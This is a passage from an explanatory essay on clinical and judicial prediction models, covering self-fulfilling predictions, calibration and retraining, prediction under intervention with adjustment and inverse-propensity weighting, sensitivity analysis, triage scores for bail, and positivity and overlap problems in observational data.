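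These results assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors used to treat everyone or no one, the model leads them to treat exactly one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real treatment policies are rarely so uniform. If doctors already treated some of each group, or the model uses age and ten blood tests, many groups can change at once, and a single AUC cannot separate those changes. The paper leaves these cases to later work. In its simulations of the simple setting over a range of plausible values, harmful self-fulfilling models occurred without extreme treatment effects, and even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. In some runs the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

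### Calibration before and after

Calibration behaves differently. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the historical data and still calibrated after doctors start using it, then using it made no difference to average outcomes in either group. The proof needs one line. For each group,

new outcome rate − old outcome rate = (new share treated − old share treated) × average effect.

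A model that is calibrated on past data predicts the old rate. If it is also calibrated after deployment, the old and new rates are equal, so the left side is zero. One of the factors on the right must then be zero, which means that either doctors treat the group as they always did or the treatment has no average effect on it. For the fast tumours, the right side is (0 − 1) × 20 points, so calibration after deployment is off by 20 points.

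A model that changes patients' outcomes must lose its calibration, whether it helps or harms them. This is a problem for the common view that a good model stays calibrated. But the direction of the error shows whether the group is doing better or worse than it used to, since survival will be above the prediction in the first case and below it in the second. We can therefore distinguish the two hospitals by their calibration, though not by their AUC. This works only because the old predictions reflect the old outcome rates, which makes the check a before-and-after comparison. If a new drug arrives in the same year, or patients start coming in sicker, the comparison will include those effects along with the model's.

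The theorem is also about averages. If withdrawing a treatment saves ten patients in a group and kills ten others, the group's survival rate and the model's calibration do not change. When a model uses more features, harms and benefits can cancel out in the same way between different kinds of patients who share a score.

### Useful models that look worse

The bottom row of the table includes a model that works but appears to fail. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh gave this problem its usual name in their 2019 paper *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates it with a model that warns when a ward patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the warning is recorded as a false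 alarm.

Acting on a model's predictions can greatly reduce its accuracy. Suppose 1,000 high-risk patients have a 40% chance of shock and 1,000 low-risk patients have a 10% chance. A model that assigns patients these risks has an AUC of 0.70. Doctors treat the high-risk group and cut its risk to 15%, which prevents 250 cases, and the AUC falls to 0.56. If the treatment worked a little better and cut the risk to 10%, the AUC would be 0.50, the same as tossing a coin.

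A hospital that judged the model by these figures might switch it off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a model's success in helping patients may explain some disappointing evaluations, such as a 2021 study of a widely used sepsis model, although a model may also score badly because it doesn't suit the new hospital. To start telling these explanations apart, the intensive-care paper recommends recording how often clinicians follow the model's advice. Success cannot explain the drop in accuracy if they usually ignore the advice, but it becomes a serious possibility if they usually follow it.

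### What retraining does

People usually retrain a model on recent data when its accuracy drops. In the radiotherapy example, retraining removes the only warning of harm, which was that drop in accuracy. The retrained model predicts 20% survival for fast tumours and 60% for slow ones, which is now correct. Doctors continue to withhold the therapy from the fast group, so the predictions stay accurate and the 200 extra deaths continue. This is consistent with the calibration theorem. The retrained model changes nothing because doctors were already following the harmful policy when its training data were collected.

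The intensive-care paper describes the same pattern with ECMO, the heart-lung machine. A model predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, which is below the hospital's 10% cut-off for ECMO. The hospital stops giving ECMO to such patients, and more of them die. After retraining, the model predicts 0% survival. Later improvements in ECMO go unnoticed because nobody in this group receives it.

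Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, for instance, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the population of people and outcomes that results when someone uses that model. The model's performative risk is its average loss ℓ, or prediction error, on the population that it helps to create:

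PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. The retrained radiotherapy model is performatively stable.

The paper uses a biased coin to separate the two ideas. Suppose the coin's chance of landing heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is about 72.2%, because that forecast makes the chance of heads 72.2%. But the forecast with the lowest squared error is 75%, which makes the true chance 72.5%. Overstating the chance makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the small inaccuracy adds.

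In the radiotherapy example, retraining lowers the squared error again, from 0.22 to 0.20. The error was highest under past practice, at 0.24. Performative risk with an ordinary prediction loss measures how predictable people's outcomes have become, not how good those outcomes are, so neither a stable model nor an optimal one is necessarily good for patients.

Whether retraining converges depends on how strongly people respond to the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges quickly if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the population. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, add that the stable points can be far from optimal. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a single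 stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute, but a mixture of several models can still be stable.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) examines the case where people with higher scores get more help, which lowers their risk. In its simplest example, high predicted risk of flu leads to widespread vaccination, flu becomes rare, and a model trained on the new data implies that nobody needs the vaccine. The same would happen with the sepsis model if doctors acted on scores above 30%. After one retraining, it predicts 15% for the high-risk group, so doctors stop treating them. The rate of shock returns to 40%, the next version predicts 40%, and treatment resumes.

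If doctors respond less strongly to the score, it can settle at a stable value. Suppose the untreated risk is 40% and their care subtracts half of the current score from it. Successive versions of the score are then 40%, 20%, 30% and 25%, approaching 26.7%. If their care subtracts the whole score, the versions alternate between 40% and 0% forever. Liley and colleagues show that convergence depends on whether a one-point rise in the score lowers the resulting risk by less than one point near the settled value. Even a settled score is of doubtful use, because it is the risk that remains after the care the score prompts. The paper gives an example in which acting on the settled score fails to minimise bad outcomes within a budget.

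ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation of these effects in hospitals. After one retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, its ability to avoid flagging people who will survive. Using one model can also distort the data for another. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if a kidney-injury model was already in use, because doctors had been acting on the kidney warnings. The sizes of these losses depend on how the simulated doctors respond, so they don't reliably predict the losses at any real hospital. Akhil Vaid's team at Mount Sinai ran the study and recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected (Mount Sinai, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*).

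With such a record, developers could give affected outcomes less weight in training, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes. It also suggests learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a bleak prediction. But doctors probably had reasons for these exceptions, so the patients may not resemble the rest. Withholding the score from a random set of patients, as Liley and colleagues suggest, would avoid this problem. In the radiotherapy example, doctors would presumably go on treating everyone in this hold-out set, and 40% of those with fast tumours would survive, compared with 20% elsewhere. However, when a model is useful, the hold-out patients miss the benefit.

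### Why randomise hospitals or doctors?

Monitoring can show that accuracy has changed and, with treatment records, that care has changed too, but it is much harder to use it to show why outcomes changed. van Amsterdam and colleagues think it may sometimes be right to require hospitals to track outcomes and treatment policy in subgroups chosen in advance, but they warn that other policies and general trends can distort any before-and-after comparison. They offer their AUC table for working out whether a model deployed without a proper test has already done harm, and don't recommend it for new models.

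They prefer a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to a random selection of caregivers and compares outcomes for all their patients with outcomes for the other caregivers' patients. Cooper's team had proposed a similar test for the pneumonia project in 1997. In the radiotherapy example, the trial would show 50% of patients surviving in clinics without the model and 40% in clinics with it. The comparison doesn't depend on the AUC, calibration or any theory about which tumours respond to radiation. A new drug introduced halfway through would reach both sets of clinics, so it wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the model.

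Randomising whole clinics or doctors also avoids a weakness of hold-out sets. With a hold-out set, a doctor who has learned from the model that fast-growing tumours mean a poor prognosis may apply the same rule to patients without a score, which would hide part of the harm.

Such trials are expensive and can take years, and according to the intensive-care paper, a model may be out of date by the end. A trial also evaluates one version of a model, as used by the doctors who took part, so the result may no longer apply after the model is retrained.

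### What regulators ask developers to monitor

Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the monitoring described in US and European guidance centres mostly on predictive performance. They examined the US Food and Drug Administration's 2021 and 2023 principles for machine learning in medical devices, and the 2023 text of the European Medicines Agency's reflection paper on AI in the development and use of medicines.

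The FDA has since added detail without clearly changing this emphasis. In August 2025 it issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer change an approved device without a new application if the plan already describes the change. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the recommendations are nonbinding and that the plans include performance requirements for each change. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, a broader FDA document on managing AI devices over their lifetime includes recommendations for monitoring after release to detect problems such as drift, a change in a model's performance over time. By the calibration theorem, a useful model must show some drift. A developer who treated all drift as a fault would retrain the radiotherapy model, restore its calibration and leave the harmful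 policy in place. Liley and colleagues called an earlier version of the FDA's approach, from 2019, potentially seriously flawed for this reason.

The FDA has not yet finalized the lifetime document. Its list of planned guidance puts the final version on the B-list, the second of two priority lists. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI was among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. The agency had asked for comments by December 2025 on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices (Yoo and Bailey, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). In August 2026 it also requested views on monitoring devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Reporting standards for researchers have a similar gap, because TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for papers on prediction models, does not require authors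 to report how treatment prompted by a model might alter its later performance.

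## How can a model predict what would happen under each treatment option?

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin wants to know the patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with the drug and without it. Statisticians call estimating these risks prediction under intervention. For each option a, the model estimates E[Y(a) | X], the average outcome that people with characteristics X would have if they all received option a. If a = 0 means no statin, E[Y(0) | X] is the untreated risk. The difference between the two options' risks is the CATE.

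If an ordinary risk model includes treatment as an input, switching that input from "no" to "yes" can mislead a doctor about what treatment would do. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, tried this with a model trained on British primary-care records and an imaginary patient called Jane, who is 65 and has type 2 diabetes and raised blood pressure. Her predicted risk was 15.3% without blood-pressure drugs and 17.7% with them, even though trials have found that these drugs prevent heart disease. Doctors tend to prescribe them to people who are already at higher risk, and the model's other inputs evidently didn't capture all of that risk.

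### The adjustment formula

To see how to correct for this, suppose 10,000 people have the same age, sex and smoking history, which are the only inputs (X) to a simple risk model. Their records also show whether they had high cholesterol (L), and doctors prescribed statins mainly to those who did.

| | Took statins | Heart attacks and strokes | Took no statins | Heart attacks and strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
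| High cholesterol | 3,000 | 450 (15%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| Normal cholesterol | 1,000 | 75 (7.5%) | 5,000 | 500 (10%) |
| Everyone | 4,000 | 525 (13.1%) | 6,000 | 700 (11.7%) |

Statins cut the risk by a quarter in both cholesterol groups, but people who took them fell ill more often overall because most of them had high cholesterol. Cholesterol is a confounder because it influenced both who got the drug and who fell ill.

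To estimate the risk under option a, start by averaging over the cholesterol groups:

E[Y(a) | X] = Σ E[Y(a) | X, L = l] × P(L = l | X), summed over the values l of L.

This is only arithmetic, but it contains potential outcomes that the records don't show for everyone. Let A be the option each person actually received. If there is no unmeasured confounding, then among people with the same X and L, those who received option a would fare the same under it, on average, as those who didn't. That allows the first replacement:

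E[Y(a) | X, L = l] = E[Y(a) | A = a, X, L = l].

The second replacement uses consistency, which means that a person who received option a had the outcome Y(a):

E[Y(a) | A = a, X, L = l] = E[Y | A = a, X, L = l].

Everything on the right is now in the records if positivity holds, so that some people with each combination of X and L received option a. Putting the pieces together gives the adjustment formula:

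E[Y(a) | X] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L = l] × P(L = l | X).

In the example, 40% of people have high cholesterol. The risk if everyone took statins is therefore 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 7.5% = 10.5%, and the risk if nobody did is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%. If X included cholesterol and every other confounder, the formula would reduce to E[Y | A = a, X], and the shortcut of switching the treatment input would work.

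Consistency can fail when one label covers several treatments. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of insulin, which may work differently through a pump than by injection. If the records list only "insulin", a prediction "with insulin" refers to whatever mixture of the two methods past patients used. The paper also describes how the no-confounding assumption can fail, for instance when doctors choose a treatment partly based on what patients tell them about their quality of life, but nobody records the answers in the data.

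### Inverse-propensity weighting

Another way to estimate the same risks is to model how people came to be treated instead of modeling their outcomes. The propensity is the probability that a person with given characteristics received the treatment. Three-quarters of the people with high cholesterol took statins, so each person who did counts as 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 people. A sixth of the people with normal cholesterol took statins, so each person who did counts as six people.

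The 450 events in the first group become 600 and the 75 in the second become 450, which makes 1,050 events among a weighted 10,000 people, or 10.5%. For the people without statins, the weights are 4 and 1.2, and the weighted total is 800 + 600 = 1,400 events, or 14%. In symbols,

E[Y(a) | X] = E[ 1{A = a} × Y ÷ P(A = a | X, L) | X ],

where 1{A = a} is 1 for people who received option a and 0 for everyone else. Within each cholesterol group, dividing by the propensity exactly cancels the share of people who received the option. What remains is that group's average outcome under the option, as in the adjustment formula.

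With real data, the adjustment formula requires a good model of outcomes, and weighting requires a good model of doctors' choices. Some estimators combine the two and give the right answer if either model is right. Weighting becomes unstable when propensities are close to zero, because a few people are then weighted to represent thousands.

### Four ways to handle past treatment

Developers who want to predict untreated risk nearly always have records that include treated patients. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018) compared four ways of dealing with this in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*. They used simulated data, where they knew the true risks. In one scenario, half the patients were on treatment at each of two times, sicker patients were more likely to be treated, and treatment halved the odds of a bad outcome each time. They counted how many patients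 each model would place above a 40% threshold for starting treatment.

| How the model handles past treatment | What it estimates | Patients above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Risk under past practice | 2.9% |
| Excludes patients already on treatment at the start | Risk if treatment doesn't start now but may start later | 14.9% |
| Adds treatment at the start as a predictor, then sets it to "no" | The same | 15.1% |
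| Models treatment over the whole period | Risk if treatment never starts | 29.2% |

Only the last method estimated untreated risk correctly. The second and third missed about half the patients who should have qualified because, like QRISK3, they ignored treatment that began later. When the simulated data came from a randomised trial in which nobody in the untreated group started treatment later, every method worked except the one that ignored treatment.

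Developers cannot avoid the problem by also excluding everyone who started treatment later. Patients who stay off statins for ten years are often those whose cholesterol and blood pressure stayed low, so they tend to do better than other patients who looked similar at the start. Ending a patient's follow-up on the day treatment begins has a related flaw, unless the decision to treat depended only on what the doctor knew at the start.

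Each of these choices defines a different risk, and the estimates can differ widely, as van Geloven and colleagues showed using records of 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the estimated chance of dying within ten years was 43% with transplants allocated as in the past, and 59% to 62%, depending on the method, if nobody received a transplant. The chance of dying before getting a transplant was 34%. A patient might want to know any of these, but only the risk if nobody received a transplant is the untreated risk.

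### When treatment starts during follow-up

Suppose a patient isn't taking statins today, but her cholesterol rises over the next three years and her doctor then prescribes them. Her cholesterol in year three is a confounder, because it influenced the prescription and also affects her risk. A model can't use it as an input, since nobody knows it on the day of the prediction. Including year-three cholesterol would also hide part of the benefit for patients who started statins earlier, because statins work largely by lowering cholesterol.

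Weighting deals with this one year at a time. If a patient's history gave her an 80% chance of staying off statins in the first year and a 50% chance in the second, and she did stay off, her weight is 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5. She stands for herself and for similar patients who started. In practice, Sperrin and colleagues' 2018 study used a stabilised version, which keeps the weights from growing so large:

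weight = Π P(Aₖ | past treatment, X₀) ÷ P(Aₖ | past treatment, X₀, …, Xₖ), multiplied over the years k.

Aₖ is the patient's treatment in year k, X₀ is what the doctor knows at the start, and X₁ to Xₖ are later measurements. After weighting, the developer fits a marginal structural model, which uses only X₀ and the treatment history. Setting treatment to "no" in every year then gives the untreated risk.

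The 2018 study applied this to 2,974,812 English patients, 5.7% of whom started statins during follow-up. The predicted ten-year risk was above 10% for 22.6% of patients in a model that ignored later statin use and for 26.2% in the weighted model.

*Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* (Xu, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) used the same database but took the effect of statins from trials, assuming a 25% reduction in risk for everyone. About 14% of the 1.7 million patients started statins. Accounting for this raised average predicted risk only from 17.3% to 18.5% for men of 65 and from 9.9% to 10.4% for women of 65, and few people crossed the 10% threshold for treatment. So the correction can change few decisions even if it is right in principle, especially when only a minority start treatment and its effect is moderate.

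### Decisions that come up again

If a doctor can reconsider treatment next year, a model's developer has to define "without treatment" precisely. *Risk-based decision making* (Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2023) lists what the developer has to specify: who the patients are, when doctors will use the prediction and which measurements will be available then, which options they are choosing between and for how long, and which outcome matters and by when.

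Their main example is childbirth. At the start of labour, a doctor might ask for the risk of harm if the woman has a vaginal delivery whatever happens. Or the doctor might ask for the risk if she begins labour and has a caesarean later should the usual reasons arise. The second risk will be lower if later caesareans prevent harm, and it is usually closer to the choice the doctor actually faces. For a decision at time k, the quantity to estimate is

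P(Y(aₖ, aₖ₊₁, …) = 1 | measurements so far, treatment so far, no event yet),

where the a's are the planned options from that moment on and Y is the outcome by the chosen date.

Using the model repeatedly creates another difficulty. The model fixes the effect of blood-pressure drugs at a value from trials, and it predicts that Jane's ten-year risk is 12.8% with the drugs and 17.3% without. She starts taking them, and three months later her blood pressure has fallen from 140 to 120. Nothing else has changed, so her risk on treatment should still be about 12.8%. The model now gives 11.1% because it counts the benefit twice, once because she is on the drugs and again because her blood pressure is lower.

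Sperrin and colleagues fix this in their 2026 paper by continuing to enter the blood pressure Jane had before treatment. Her predicted risks are then 13.0% and 17.5% at both visits. Because this becomes awkward with many treatments, they also propose a model with two parts. The first is an ordinary prediction of her risk at the first visit, and the second adjusts that risk for changes in blood pressure, cholesterol and weight, using effects taken mostly from published reviews. In this model, Jane's risk starts at 16.9% and would be 12.6% with a statin, or 15.2% if she changed her diet and lost enough weight to lower her body mass index by five points. The model relies on the strong assumption that lowering blood pressure by a given amount brings the same benefit through blood pressure however a patient achieves it.

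### Checking predictions when only one option was observed

As in the child-welfare example, a correct model of untreated risk can look wrong when developers test it against everyone's recorded outcomes. It can also look wrong when they test it only on patients who stayed untreated, as the 2018 statin study did. In the invented example, the true untreated risk is 14%, but only 11.7% of the people who took no statins had a heart attack or stroke, so a correct model would appear to overestimate the risk.

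Keogh and van Geloven (2023) describe a better check in *Prediction under interventions*. To test predictions of what would happen if patients never took statins, the analyst ends each patient's follow-up when they start a statin and weights the remaining patients by the inverse of their probability of having stayed off the drug so far. The weighted group represents all the patients as if none had taken statins, and the analyst uses it to compute calibration, squared error and a version of the AUC. In the invented example, the weighted rate is the correct 14%. To test predictions for another option, such as always taking statins, the analyst repeats the process with patients who followed that option.

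The check can fail on real records. When the 2026 paper applied it to the two-part model, the model appeared miscalibrated, but a few patients had very large weights and the effective sample size was a small fraction of the number of patients. The paper's main validation instead calculated what each patient's outcome would have been under another treatment, using the same treatment effects that the model assumed. This can test how well the rest of the model predicts, but it can't detect a wrong treatment effect. When the paper varied the assumed effects, calibration across the whole cohort barely changed.

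Weighting also relies on the same assumption as the model it tests. If the example's records didn't include cholesterol, a developer would estimate an untreated risk of 11.7%, and a weighted check on similar records would also find 11.7%. The model would pass the check even though its estimate was wrong by 2.3 percentage points.

### When a confounder is missing from the records

Without cholesterol in the records, statins would appear in the same analysis to raise the risk by about 1.5 points, when they actually lower it by 3.5. Adding more patients would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. The error can also make a drug look better than it is, as when health-conscious people are more likely to take it.

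A sensitivity analysis asks how strong a missing factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the unrecorded factor adds δ percentage points to a person's risk with or without statins. Let p₁ be the share of statin users who have it and p₀ the share of non-users. The factor then adds δ × p₁ to the users' average risk and δ × p₀ to the non-users', so

true effect = recorded difference − δ × (p₁ − p₀).

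The analyst can't estimate δ, p₁ or p₀ from these records, and so tries a range of plausible values. Starting from the recorded difference of +1.5 points, the corrected effects of statins on risk are:

| Added risk from the factor (δ) | 10 points commoner among users | 30 points commoner | 60 points commoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | +1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| 10 points | +0.5 | −1.5 | −4.5 |

The apparent harm disappears once δ × (p₁ − p₀) reaches 1.5 percentage points. A factor that adds 10 points of risk would do that if it were only 15 points more common among users. Judging whether such a factor exists takes medical knowledge, but the analyst can compare it with recorded factors. Doctors look for high cholesterol when prescribing statins, and it would easily be strong enough, so the conclusion that statins cause harm would be very fragile.

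Some findings hold up under this kind of test. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959), Cornfield and colleagues considered whether a hidden trait made people both smoke and develop lung cancer. They pointed out that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a trait that explained all of the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had proposed a plausible trait that met this condition.

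A randomised trial offers a more direct test. Observational studies, including the large US Nurses' Health Study, had linked hormone therapy after menopause with less heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. The trial stopped early in 2002 and reported a 29% higher risk of coronary heart disease in the hormone group.

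Hernán and colleagues (2008), in *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments*, reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study in the same way as the trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who hadn't. The rate of heart disease was 42% higher among the starters in the first two years, though with wide uncertainty, and 4% lower over the whole follow-up. They concluded that differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause could explain most of the remaining gap between the two studies. A good part of the original conflict therefore came from how researchers had set up the comparison, rather than from unrecorded differences between the women, which had seemed the natural explanation. Better analysis could fix this problem without any new variables.

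The statin studies leave more doubt. The 2018 model estimated that statins lowered the odds of heart disease by about 10%, while Xu and colleagues took a 25% reduction in risk from trials. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and the 2018 study assumed that patients who started statins never stopped, which would make the estimated effect smaller. Still, we would also expect a weaker benefit if doctors gave statins to sicker patients for reasons missing from the records. The 2026 paper had a worse problem, because the treatment effects it estimated from the records came out reversed. This is a good reason to take the effect from trials where they exist, although it then has to hold for patients unlike those who took part.

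### Triage scores

Court risk scores raise the same problem, because they usually estimate what a defendant would do if released and leave out what would happen under any other decision. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose scoring the outcomes under every decision. With two options, release and cash bail, and rearrest as the outcome, there are four types of defendant:

| Type | If released | If the judge sets cash bail |
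|---|---|---|
| Safe | No rearrest | No rearrest |
| Preventable | Rearrest | No rearrest |
| Backlash | No rearrest | Rearrest |
| Hopeless | Rearrest | Rearrest |

A risk score groups the preventable and hopeless types together, since police would rearrest both after release. Suppose two groups of 100 defendants each have a 30% chance of rearrest if released, so a risk score rates them the same. Bail would lower that chance to 10% in the first group and leave it at 30% in the second. Suppose also that society counts a rearrest as one unit of harm and each use of bail as a tenth of a unit. Releasing either group leads to 30 units of harm. Setting bail for everyone leads to 20 units in the first group (10 from bail and 10 from rearrests) and 40 in the second (10 from bail and 30 from rearrests), so a judge should set bail only for the first.

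As with the deaths in the earlier drug example, we can't tell from the risk under each decision how many defendants of each type there are. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the loss to be a sum of two parts, one that depends on the outcome under the chosen decision and one that depends on the outcome under the alternative. The total loss then depends only on the risk under each decision, which prediction under intervention supplies.

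The second part lets a court count regret, such as an extra penalty for setting bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Additivity limits how well this works. In the version used for the analysis, regret at not setting bail can also count against releasing a safe defendant, even though release was the right decision. With only two options and two outcomes, any such scheme is equivalent to one without regret, so the practical gain over a risk score comes from including the risk under bail.

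Imai and colleagues applied the framework to their own trial in four Utah counties. The trial had 9,855 cases, and they analysed only each person's first arrest. It randomly determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment and its release recommendation. The assessment is a widely used American risk score that combines age with eight facts about criminal history. Judges' decisions were stricter than the recommendations. They set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of cases without the score and 46.1% with it.

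The more harm the analysis attributed to bail itself, the more often decisions made with the score were better than those made without it, as one would expect since decisions made with the score were more lenient. For missed court dates, the best simple rule used bail much less under some of these assumptions about harm once the analysis counted the dates that defendants would miss even on bail. The paper doesn't build a triage score for judges to use, and a court would have to decide how to weigh the harms.

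The trial randomised the score, not bail, so the estimated risks under bail and release still depend on there being no unmeasured confounding. This assumption is unusually plausible in Utah because judges made these first decisions from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the arresting officers' written statements. They adjusted for the content of those statements using a language model's internal representations of them. In most courts and hospitals, the decision-maker also sees the person and may notice things that the records don't capture.

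## What can be learned when past practice always treated certain cases?

Adjustment and weighting can correct for how doctors chose whom to treat, but only if some patients of every relevant kind received each option. The pneumonia records didn't meet this condition at all, because every patient went to hospital. More often, the condition fails only for some patients, as when doctors treat everyone with one diagnosis but disagree about whether to treat the rest.

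Positivity, also called overlap, rules out such gaps. If e(X) is the propensity of people with characteristics X, and X includes every confounder, positivity requires

0 < e(X) < 1

for every X that occurs in the population. Many statistical methods need a stricter version, η ≤ e(X) ≤ 1 − η, where η is a fixed number above zero, such as 0.05.

Researchers often do not address the positivity condition. Of the 79 studies reviewed in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, 54 neither mentioned it nor reported checking it.

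### Rules and small numbers

Positivity fails structurally when a rule forbids one option. Doctors don't knowingly give penicillin to patients who are allergic to it. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* describes stroke guidelines under which patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke don't qualify for clot-dissolving drugs. Collecting more records from the same hospitals won't fill these gaps.

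Positivity can also fail by chance, because a sample contains too few people of some kind. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give an invented dataset in which all 15 people with one combination of characteristics received the treatment. A rule may have required this, but it could also have happened by chance. If 1% of such people go untreated, a sample of 15 would include no untreated person 86% of the time. A sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time, so more data would help if chance was the reason.

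The 15 records look the same under both explanations, and only knowledge of how doctors decide can distinguish the two. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) adds that overfitting the propensity model can make overlap look worse than it is. It recommends always showing the estimated propensities in each treatment group and reporting how many people fall outside a range chosen in advance.

### What weighting and outcome models do in a gap

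Inverse-propensity weights grow without limit as the chance of receiving an option approaches zero. The weight is 2 when the chance is 50%, 100 at 1%, and 1,000 at 0.1%. *Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* (2026) reports an example with 1,820 students, of whom only 196 had not submitted an early assignment. The largest weight was 38.64. The effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw² for weights w, was about 510, so the weighted estimate was roughly as precise as one from 510 equally weighted students.

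When a group's propensity is exactly 1, the formula for the untreated risk divides by zero. No large weight appears to warn the analyst, because the group has no untreated people to weight, and the group may drop out of the estimate. In the three-group hospital example, everyone in A received the drug, a random half of B did, and no one in C did. To estimate the untreated risk, a program would count B's 500 untreated patients twice and C's 1,000 patients once. Dividing by the total weight gives a death rate of 500 ÷ 2,000, or 25%. The same calculation for the drug uses A and B and gives 130 ÷ 2,000, or 6.5%. The drug seems to reduce risk by 18.5 percentage points, although its true average benefit is 6 points. No weight is larger than 2, so a check for extreme weights would miss the error. The analyst would have to notice that the weighted patients add up to 2,000 instead of 3,000.

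An outcome model fills the gap by extrapolating. Suppose the model assumes the drug cuts risk by the same proportion in all three groups. In B, the drug cuts risk from 10% to 8%, or by a fifth. The model therefore estimates that A's untreated risk is 6.25% and that the drug would lower C's risk from 40% to 32%.

| Group | Benefit according to the model | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.25 points | 15 points |
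| B | 2 points | 2 points |
| C | 8 points | 1 point |

The model fits all four recorded death rates perfectly but ranks the groups in reverse order. No test on held-out records from the same hospital could reveal this error, because the model is wrong only about combinations that never occurred.

More flexible models don't remove the problem. Zivich and colleagues describe fitting a random forest to estimate the propensities in their small dataset. Whether the analysis appeared to work depended on the minimum number of people required at the end of each branch of the forest's decision trees. With a minimum of ten, the estimates resembled those of a simple logistic regression, but with a minimum of five, the forest could estimate the 15 people's chance of going untreated as zero, and weighting failed.

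### More variables, less overlap

Analysts usually try to reduce confounding by recording more about each patient, but records that capture more of what doctors knew also make it easier to predict whom they treated. Suppose half of all patients receive a treatment, and each of several independent symptoms doubles the odds of receiving it. A patient with one symptom has a propensity of 67%. With five symptoms it is 97%, and with ten it is 99.9%. If an analyst leaves out most of the symptoms, overlap is good but confounding is severe. Including them reduces the confounding but leaves hardly any untreated patients to compare with the sickest ones.

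D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, work out how demanding strict overlap becomes as the number of characteristics, p, grows. If half the patients received the treatment and the characteristics are uncorrelated within each treatment group, the average gap between treated and untreated patients, in standard deviations, can be at most

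√(1 ÷ [η(1 − η)] − 4) ÷ √p.

For η = 0.1, this limit is 0.84 standard deviations with 10 characteristics, 0.27 with 100 and 0.08 with 1,000. A study with 1,000 such characteristics can therefore satisfy strict overlap only if its treated and untreated patients are nearly identical on average. The limit applies to the whole population, so a larger sample doesn't loosen it.

Strict overlap also means that no classifier can predict treatment with more than 1 − η accuracy, so analysts can use a classifier to check for violations. If it can tell treated patients from untreated ones 97% of the time, strict overlap with η = 0.1 cannot hold.

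The limit is less severe when many variables measure the same thing, or when doctors' decisions depend on only a few of them. It also helps to leave out variables that affect treatment but have no other connection to the outcome, such as which doctor was on duty, because including them reduces overlap without removing any confounding. D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for ways to remove such information. But an analyst has to judge which variables qualify, and removing the wrong ones brings confounding back.

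### Trimming and overlap weights

The most common remedy is trimming, which removes people whose propensity, or estimated probability of being treated, is close to 0 or 1. In *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009) recommend dropping everyone whose propensity is outside 0.1 to 0.9. In many datasets, this range is a good approximation to the one that gives the most precise estimate.

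Removing data can improve precision because some records mostly add noise. The working-paper version, *Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006), illustrates this with men and women. If outcomes vary equally in every group, the variance of the estimated effect for a group of n people is proportional to 1 ÷ [n × e(1 − e)], where e is the share treated. Suppose a study has equal numbers of men and women, and half the women but only 1% of the men were treated. The estimated effect for women alone then has a variance about 85% lower than the estimate for everyone, despite using half the sample.

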